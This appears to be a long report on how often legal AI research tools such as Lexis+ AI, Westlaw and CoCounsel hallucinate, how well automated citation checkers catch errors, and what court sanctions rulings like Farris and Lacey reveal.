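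Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. By a rough calculation, length explains less than half of the gap. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words each time and its error rate per word had stayed the same, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw.

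Hallucinations also occurred in every category of question. They were slightly more common when the answer depended on place or time, but the rates were high for ordinary research questions too.

### A real case by a fictional judge

A tool could meet the terms of LexisNexis's promise and still mislead a lawyer. When asked about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI supplied a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which a federal trial court in Virginia decided on January 11, 2010.

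Almost everything else about the answer was wrong. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, not Wilgarten or Ellis. The answer mentioned an appeal from "Judge Ellis's decision", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that Wilgarten wrote it. The opinion was hardly notable, since the court never published it and only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it. The correct response was that LexisNexis had no record of a judge named Wilgarten.

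The researchers think the search step fetched the case because its text resembled the question. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the word "judge" appears nine times in the roughly 900-word order. The model then described the document as if it answered the question.

Other real citations contradicted the claims they were attached to. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. In another answer, it presented a California rule on searching cars as still valid and cited the case that had overruled it. Both decisions were real and on the right subject, so a lawyer who clicked either link would have had to read the decision to discover the error.

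The tool also may not always have met even the narrow standard. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. The tool would have failed the standard only if those citations had links, because LexisNexis never promised that unlinked citations were real.

### Why the tools went wrong

All three products displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer what had probably gone wrong. They identified four causes. Many hallucinations had more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

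| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the most relevant documents. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Sometimes a tool needs to do legal reasoning before it can search well. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

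An authority is inapplicable if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or if a later decision has overruled it. Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court when asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule. The researchers could not tell whether the model had failed to use the relevant part of the document or never received it.

A reasoning error occurs when the tool has a useful document but misinterprets it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. The tool also stated the opposite of several holdings and reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

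Ask Practical Law AI gave perhaps the clearest example of a model departing from its documents. Like Lexis+ AI, it applied the overruled "undue burden" test to abortion laws, even though all three articles it cited discuss the overruling and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Better search might have prevented many of the errors in Lexis+ AI, but Westlaw's search often found helpful documents that the model then misinterpreted. Such misinterpretation is the main objection to the sellers' argument that trusted content prevents hallucination.

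Users' false premises caused few of the errors, and the tools often corrected those premises. But according to the LLRX summary, a 2025 study by Munir and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI alongside several general chatbots and found that hallucinations increased when a question contained a false premise.

The researchers also repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Westlaw attaches a red flag to any case that is no longer good law on at least one point. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out flagged cases. Such a filter would leave the bad law in the text but remove the flagged citation that could have warned the lawyer. A gate that removes a citation therefore also has to remove the claim that depends on it.

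### The dispute over the results

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) presented the first version of the study on May 23, 2024. That version left out the Westlaw tool and compared LexisNexis's main research product with Ask Practical Law AI, a comparison critics called unfair. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also pointed out that the paper quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark against Thomson Reuters without mentioning that he was talking about Westlaw.

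One example seemed to support the critics. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, but when asked why she had dissented, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and invented further details. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the Westlaw tool the same question, it correctly replied that she had not dissented.

Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, answered that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the results a week later. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) added that the tool drew on innovations from Casetext, which had said its own assistant did not hallucinate.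 The audit did not cover that assistant.

Thomson Reuters then disputed the figures. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company put the tool's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests. In the company's statement, Dahn said that two lawyers had graded the answers to hundreds of real research questions and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford team had found more errors partly because it asked types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

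This objection has some merit. At launch, Thomson Reuters listed kinds of question that the tool did not support, including questions about particular documents, and most of the audit's 30 factual questions were of that sort. But these questions can't explain the whole difference. The tool hallucinated on about 67 of the 202 questions. Even if all 30 factual questions had produced hallucinations, removing them would leave about 37 in 172, or 22%. That is still more than double the 10% rate for errors of every kind that 90% accuracy implies. The rest of the gap could come from harder questions, stricter grading or both. Outsiders can't tell which, because Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades. The researchers released half of their data and kept the rest for future tests.

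LexisNexis raised different objections. Pfeifer said that the researchers had never contacted the company and had used a wider definition of hallucination than usual, and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He also said that a new version of the product, released in late April, fixed many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't apply to that version. LexisNexis still advertised the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, its rival's product.

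The researchers reply that they never meant to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Only the sellers know which questions lawyers ask. The researchers chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research for those, and to test the sellers' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. Ho told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that companies that say a system does not hallucinate have a responsibility to provide evidence.

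The researchers have the stronger argument about whether the tools eliminated hallucination. A claim that a design avoids hallucination covers unusual questions too, so a single confirmed failure refutes it, and neither company denied that its tool sometimes gave false answers. A different mix of questions could still have produced a much lower error rate, and Dahn may well be right about typical use. The definition of hallucination matters more for LexisNexis, because most of the audit's examples, including the Judge Wilgarten one, do not contradict its narrow promise about linked citations.

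### Tests since the audit

By 2026, the audit's percentages no longer described the tools lawyers were using. LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither. Charlotin calls it "foolish" to cite the study against sellers in 2026, because both specialist and general tools have become much better. He thinks it equally foolish to claim that any technique completely prevents hallucination, and says that practice constantly contradicts the claim.

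He is right on both points. An error rate from 2024 is weak evidence about a product from 2026. The audit's examples still show that a system can retrieve the right document and misstate it. A newer product could have a gate that prevents this, but a buyer would need evidence of the gate and not just of a better model.

The largest later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. Vals AI put 200 questions about US law, most of them contributed by law firms, to three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Vals AI collected the AI answers in July 2025 and later discarded one faulty question. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score,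 the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal tools scored between 78% and 81%. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

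Graders could give partial credit, so an average accuracy score of 80% might mean that a fifth of the answers were worthless, or that most answers left something out. These scores therefore don't support the LLRX summary's interpretation that roughly one answer in five contained errors. The lawyers apparently lost points because their answers were brief and omitted parts of the reference answer. Testing a claim about hallucination would require knowing how often a product stated something false or cited a source that didn't support it, and Vals AI didn't report this.

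The grading may also have rewarded guessing, because a tool that abstained would have scored worse than one that guessed and got part of the answer right. In eight cases, ChatGPT reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law but answered from its own knowledge, and some of these answers earned partial points. Midpage also failed to find suitable documents eight times, and Alexi did twice.

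The test was also probably easier than real research because each question came with a note on which jurisdictions to search, which removed a common source of error. Sellers could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major seller took part and then declined to have its results made public. Companies that expect or receive poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

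In a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), 127 law students completed legal tasks in late 2024 using Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. Vincent AI retrieves documents from vLex's library, and o1-preview is a reasoning model without retrieval. The students' finished work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as without AI. Students who used o1-preview produced better legal analysis but introduced more hallucinations. Both tools made students much more productive.

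This is encouraging evidence for retrieval because it suggests that lawyers could work faster without making more errors of this kind. But it doesn't show that Vincent AI never hallucinates, because the students could correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work. Even the students without AI produced some hallucinations, so doing no worse than them doesn't mean producing none. The two tools also ran on different models, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference between them.

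### Products without a public independent test

As of late 2026, no public, independent test appears to have measured how often the current research versions of CoCounsel, Protégé and Harvey hallucinate. Vals AI tested CoCounsel, Harvey and Vincent AI in February 2025, but only on other tasks, such as summarizing documents and extracting information from them, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing from the legal research results published that October. The independent evidence on Vincent AI's legal research consists mainly of the student trial, which used a 2024 version. Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT were in the legal research test, but they have changed since Vals AI ran it in July 2025.

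Harvey has continued to publish its own tests. In March 2026 it released a set of difficult US case law problems that, according to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, leading models could not solve even with web search. The set is useful for finding weaknesses and measuring progress. But Harvey selected the problems because models failed them, so the results can't show how often a tool goes wrong on ordinary questions. A seller's benchmark also can't replace an outside audit.

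Most sellers now claim only to make errors rarer, but some of their wording still implies a guarantee, which makes the lack of tests matter more. Thomson Reuters' *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom* describes professional systems as using retrieval and other features "to ensure that answers are only coming from validated materials". The Stanford team had found that Westlaw's tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases cited were real.

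Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. When Magesh and colleagues ran their audit, LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated access, so they had to enter every question by hand. Grading the answers also took expert labour. Large firms can afford their own trials but often keep the results private. Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing Harvey and published no figures, partly because checking the output took so much work that any efficiency gain was hard to measure. In 2024, Thomson Reuters proposed working with the Stanford team and others on shared benchmarks for legal AI. More than two years later, no public results from such a benchmark appear to cover the company's own research tool.

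## How well automatic citation checking works

Most sellers of legal research tools now tell lawyers to verify the citations the tools produce. Several developers offer to automate that work with citation checkers, which test whether the citations in a text exist, quote their sources accurately and support what the text says. With a perfect checker, a developer could block every unsupported statement from any model and so keep the promise to make none.

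### What each check needs

A citation to a US case contains several facts that can be wrong separately. For example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) refers to a decision that begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. The pincite, 767, is the page that should support the lawyer's statement. The rest identifies the parties, the court and the year.

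To test whether a cited case exists, a checker looks up the volume and page in an index and compares the case name it finds with the one in the brief. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup service from CourtListener, the non-profit Free Law Project's database of court opinions. The service compares citations with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find.

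To test a quotation, the checker needs the text of the opinion. Ordinary code can then compare the words, though it has to allow for conventions such as the square brackets lawyers use to mark words they have changed. To test a pincite, the checker also needs to know where each printed page begins. Testing whether the opinion supports the claim it is cited for takes a careful reading, and Hicks warns that the lookup service doesn't attempt this.

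None of these checks shows whether a decision is still good law. Hicks reports that new research by Harvey found that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a record of how later cases have treated a decision. Commercial citators have existed for decades but require a paid subscription. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to prepare.

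Statutes need a similar record of dates. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that about half cite law that has since changed. For the Supreme Court, the share was 67%. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's lump sum from the social security fund and lost because the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A checker that consulted only today's text would find that the section exists but supports the opposite answer.

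### A test with planted errors

The most detailed public test of citation checking comes from Princeton University. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The other 300 are language models' statements about what a case decided, taken from an earlier study. The researchers checked these 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

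The researchers planted five kinds of error in half of the brief excerpts:

1. Non-existent case: the citation leads nowhere.
2. Name mismatch: the name belongs to one real case, and the volume and page belong to another.
3. Wrong pincite: the case is right, but the page number points to an earlier page of the opinion.
4. Misquotation: synonyms replace one or two of the quoted words. For example, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions".
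5. Misrepresentation: the brief attributes to a real case a rule that it does not contain.

They then tested several models on 390 of the texts. Each model worked first from the text alone and then as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and keep notes, for up to 30 steps per text. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest recall, meaning the share of errors that a checker finds. It found 58.2% of them without search and 84.4% with it. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and similar search tools. Their blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives different figures for GPT-5, apparently from an earlier run. The table shows recall with search:

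| Error | GPT-5, blog post | GPT-5, paper | Claude Code, paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found every non-existent case in both runs, but these were easier to catch than many real fabrications. The researchers created them by altering citations to refer to series of law reports that don't exist, and they altered only citations found in CourtListener. In one real filing they describe, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision under a Westlaw number that belongs to a New York case. Free databases often can't resolve Westlaw numbers, so looking one up may not show whether the citation is genuine.

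The misquotation results are a good reason to leave exact comparisons to code. GPT-5 missed about 5% of misquotations and Claude Code missed 28%. Simple code would catch every one if it had the right opinion and quotation.

GPT-5 missed some errors because it didn't finish its work. Of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed, 36.7% occurred because the agent ran out of steps, and another 30.6% because it returned its answer in the wrong format, stopped early or overlooked part of the text. It also often repeated failed searches. Allowing more steps would probably help, but the excerpts contained a median of only two citations, and the longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000.

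The agent also found more than ten mistakes the lawyers themselves had made, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". A checker can therefore be useful even if it is far from reliable enough to guarantee anything.

### Why page numbers are hard to check

US court opinions are in the public domain, but their official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies often lack them. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. If a copy doesn't mark page breaks, no reader can tell from it whether a sentence is on page 511 or page 514, so the model has to find another copy, guess or leave the question open.

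In the blog post, Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score on pincites to this lack of access, not to the model's ability. Other evidence suggests that ability matters too. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage from a legal document and the text of the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. For citations to the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

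The models often accepted a page because it discussed the right subject. Some of the pages labeled wrong may have supported the passage, since three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The same error can occur when a model checks a citation to a whole opinion, not just a pincite.

### Missed errors and false alarms

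Suppose a brief contains 50 errors, ten of each kind, and GPT-5 checks it with the recall reported in the paper. On average, it finds all the non-existent cases and mismatched names but misses about 0.5 misquotations, 1.7 misrepresentations and 4.7 wrong pincites, so about seven errors remain. With the figures from the blog post, about 12 remain, eight of them wrong pincites.

A wrong pincite mostly wastes the reader's time, but the one or two misrepresented cases could mislead a court. They are now harder to suspect because every case in the brief is real.

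The checkers also raised false alarms. Precision, the share of a checker's flags that identify real errors, was 40.8% for GPT-5 and 76.1% for Claude Code. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20.

Some of these false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test texts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. A checker's reported hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how much of the law its database covers, as *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) also argues.

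A gate that blocked every citation CourtListener can't match by name, volume and page would let no invented case through, provided that the index is accurate and the software extracts every citation. But CourtListener could not find 2,854 of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from their original briefs, so the gate would also block about one genuine citation in ten.

A GPT-5 agent confirmed 40 of the missing citations by searching other sources. It accepted one because a federal court document quoted the same citation, but that document's author could have copied an invented citation from somewhere else. Accepting this kind of evidence lets a checker confirm more citations, but it no longer guarantees that the confirmed ones are real.

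False alarms are most burdensome when real errors are rare. On court opinions, Verma found that GPT-5 caught 55.5% of wrong pincites and wrongly flagged 11.6% of valid citations. If a brief has 100 citations and half of them have wrong pincites, GPT-5 raises about 28 correct flags and six false ones, so most flags are correct. If only two of the 100 are wrong, it catches about one and raises about 11 false flags. At ten minutes per flag, the reader spends nearly two hours checking valid citations to find one mistake, and may start to ignore the flags.

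Switching models mostly trades missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations but caught just 36.5% of wrong pincites, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% but wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations. When Verma told the models to verify support on the cited page, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more wrong pincites in court opinions but also raised more false alarms. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4, but the model still missed 40% of wrong pincites in opinions and 18% in briefs.

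### Checkers on the market

*Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's column for the ABA Journal, describes a growing market of commercial checkers that differ in what they check. BrentWorks CiteSentinel, which starts at $19.99 per document, tests only whether the cited cases are valid. LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener and colour-codes each case as valid or invalid. BriefCatch RealityCheck combines a database lookup with AI analysis to look for misquotations and misstated holdings.

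A lawyer could easily take a "valid" mark to mean that the case supports the argument, when the software may have checked only that the case exists. A checker that relies on CourtListener may also mark real cases invalid because the database lacks them. Black advises buyers to ask about accuracy and which databases a product uses, but gives no accuracy figures. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public, independent test of how many errors these products miss or how many false alarms they raise.

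Georgia Tech announced Mellea-LRC, an open-source checker, in *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). The tool checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Its developers tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement calls the tool accurate but doesn't give the share of false citations it found.

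### Whether newer models invent fewer citations

Checking would matter less if models stopped inventing citations. Liu and colleagues tested whether they had, using eight successive models that OpenAI had offered to free ChatGPT users, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They gave each model 92 requests for legal documents, based on real filings that had contained AI errors, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its volume and page.

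The rate of invented or misnamed citations fell from about 25% for the early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At 6.57%, if the errors are independent, a draft with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one. The rates aren't fully comparable, because newer models cited less famous cases, which are harder to recall correctly. They also cited more cases per document, so a reader had more to check. The count leaves out real cases that a model misrepresented, so the full error rate was probably higher.

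*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a larger audit of academic references, found a similarly uneven trend across 69,557 citations from ten models. Between the generations tested, the hallucination rate fell by 33.9% for OpenAI's models but rose by 8.0% for Anthropic's. Keeping only citations that at least three models produced raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, which would still leave about one bad citation in 23.

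GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so its rate may not describe current models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. Only five of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recalled any Thai law without a search tool. When the models had a search tool, 27 scored higher and six scored lower.

Even with search, the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 by the standard Thai bar examiners use. The score covers the whole answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model invents a citation. But at that level, a lawyer would probably still have to check the model's answers, even if every source it cited were real.

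### Sources that a model cites but did not use

A checker that compares a statement with its source can assess whether the source supports the statement, but not whether the model used the source to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* defines a faithful citation as one whose source both supports the statement and influenced it. If the model draws an answer from its training and then picks a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the text is the same as it would be with a faithful citation.

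Some systems are designed to write an answer first, then search for documents that support it and cite what they find. Other systems write the answer and the citations together, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

The paper tested a system of this second design, built on Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. It used the original version of the test behind the Joker example, planting words from the model's answers in other documents. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for another statement, and 12% when it was chosen at random.

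Khan and Bhuyan later showed why that 55% is poor evidence. When they repeated this version of the test on a smaller model without planting any words, the model still cited every one of the documents, because it had already cited them in its first answer. This objection does not apply to the 57% for documents the model had not cited before the experimenters added the words. Khan and Bhuyan's own rates for such documents were much lower, at most 19% for any of their four models, but they used different models and counted only citations that moved for the same claim.

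A judge reading a brief needs to know whether the cited case supports the argument, not how the lawyer's software found it. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the document it cites, matters more to the buyer of a research tool, because it determines whether the tool's answers will change when its documents do. The Command R+ paper suggests testing this by altering the relevant fact in a cited document and seeing whether the model changes its answer or relies on something else.

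Suppose a legislature amends the deposit statute so that landlords who miss the deadline keep half the money, and the vendor updates its database the same day. A model that takes its answer from the statute will give the new rule, but one that answers from memory may still give the old rule, that the landlord forfeits everything, and cite the amended section. That section is real, current and about the right subject, so a checker that treats a shared subject as support would approve the citation.

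## Court records of errors from legal AI tools

A judge's ruling that a brief contains a false citation is good evidence of the error, because someone has compared the brief with the cited source and the lawyer responsible has usually had to explain the mistake. Rulings can't show how often these errors happen, because nobody counts the briefs that lawyers prepare with AI and file without incident. They also rarely identify which part of the software failed, because the judge has to decide who is responsible for the brief, not how the tool works.

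Lawyers' explanations for these errors can also be false. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a federal government lawyer who filed a document with fabricated quotations and told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office later found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor by not mentioning that the quotations came from an AI platform.

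### Counting the cases

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the first high-profile case was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for the opinions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, records rulings from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-hallucinated material, and discussed the AI use in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin includes some decisions in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI, and he calls these exceptions a judgment call. He credits outside contributors for many of the entries, so the total depends partly on who looks for cases.

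Charlotin's database listed 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total was 1,455 in mid-May 2026. By October 10 it had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, which downloaded the database two days later. The increase doesn't show that the tools are getting worse, because more lawyers may be using AI, more judges may be checking, or Charlotin may be finding more of the rulings.

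Most of the American entries (885) involve people who represented themselves, and 587 involve lawyers. In about four-fifths of the lawyers' cases, the database doesn't name the tool. Among the 117 that do name one, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell from these numbers which kind of tool is safer without knowing how much lawyers use each. Lawyers may also be more willing to admit using a professional product than a chatbot.

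The database probably undercounts subtle errors, because a misdescribed real case is harder to notice than an invented one. Tools that retrieve real documents are more likely to misdescribe a case than invent one, so they may look safer in court records than they are.

### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

The clearest ruling on a tool sold to lawyers is *United States v. Farris* (2026), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes, and the trial judge applied a sentencing increase for his leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase.

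The judges first suspected AI when they saw the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which pointed to Thomson Reuters' assistant. They then checked the sources and found that three quotations did not appear in them. They searched other relevant authorities for the same or similar words and found none, so Howe did not seem to have attributed real quotations to the wrong sources.

According to one quotation, supposedly from the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant in an offense. Another accompanied a claim that the Sixth Circuit had reversed an enhancement on similar facts in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it.

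The third concerned *United States v. Anthony*, in which the court did vacate an enhancement, but on a narrow point about the counting method for that enhancement. The brief said the court vacated it because no evidence showed that the defendant supervised anyone, when the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor.

The three citations did as follows on the four properties:

| Source | Existence | Quotation fidelity | Support | Correctness |
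|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines commentary | Yes | No | Not decided | Not decided |
| *Washington* | Yes | No | No | No, the court upheld the enhancement |
| *Anthony* | Yes | No | No | Partly, the court vacated the enhancement for another reason |

A gate that checked only whether the cited sources exist would have passed all three. Ordinary code could have flagged every false quotation by comparing it with the source, and quotation by pointer would have prevented them. Neither method would have corrected the claim that *Washington* reversed the enhancement, because the brief made that claim in its own words.

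Howe said that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then worked on it in the same file for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way, and it repeated two of the false quotations. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had never used it like this for an appeal. He conceded that AI had produced the three quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft.

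The court removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk. Howe had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career, and the judges credited his candor, but they called his conduct inexcusable. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) dates the original brief to October 21, 2025, so the appeal started again more than five months later.

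The opinion doesn't identify which CoCounsel function the staff member used. If the software worked only from the uploaded documents, the model may have generated the quotations from its training, and the case would provide little evidence about retrieval. If the software retrieved *Washington* and *Anthony* from Westlaw, the model misstated opinions it had just received, as Westlaw's research tool sometimes did in the Stanford audit. The opinion also doesn't mention whether anyone ran a citation check in the product.

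The opinion also does not reproduce CoCounsel's original draft, so outsiders can't tell what Howe changed in those six hours. He might have rewritten an accurate description of a case or deleted a warning. Thomson Reuters does not appear to have commented publicly on the ruling.

Even with these gaps, *Farris* is strong evidence against a broad claim that legal AI tools eliminate confabulation. If Howe's account is right, a professional product generated three false quotations, and nothing in the product, as his office used it, blocked them. The case is much weaker evidence against any particular design, because nobody has shown which design was in use.

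### An outline made with three tools

The errors in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a federal insurance case in Los Angeles, were even harder to trace. One of the plaintiff's lawyers used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who turned it into a brief. They didn't know he had used AI, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

The sanctions order, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), refers only to "various AI tools". ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* quotes the lawyer's declaration, which named CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are Thomson Reuters products for lawyers, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. The order does not match the errors to the tools, so Gemini might have produced all of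 them or none.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. The lawyer then reviewed every citation himself and listed ten problems:

- Two cases appeared not to exist.
- Six real cases came with quotations that were false or should not have been in quotation marks.
- Two real cases had only the wrong page number.

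An existence check would therefore have found only two of the ten. Yet many of the legal rules in the brief were roughly right. For example, the brief cited *Booth v. Allstate*, an apparently nonexistent case, for the rule that an insurer cannot use legal privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. The lawyers said that courts in other states had held much the same. If so, the brief stated the rule almost correctly but cited an invented case for it. The false description in *Farris*, by contrast, was of a real case, *Washington*.

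Wilner was unimpressed by the argument that the law was nearly right. The invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least interested him, and he discovered they were invented only when he tried to read them. He wrote that he had almost included them in a judicial order. He struck the briefs, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and refused the documents they had sought for their client, who had done nothing wrong.

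The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had a similar difficulty in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026). According to Vaquill AI, the lawyer named products from Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court did not determine which source had produced the errors. Both companies had once advertised safeguards against hallucination, but the ruling doesn't establish whether those safeguards failed.

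### Mistaken beliefs about what the software checks

In the second State Farm case, which is unrelated to *Lacey*, the insurer's own outside lawyers made the errors. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, who lost her home after a fire, sued State Farm and others over delayed repairs. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports from the court filings that one of the insurer's lawyers confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings. The lawyer also found wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the cases cited.

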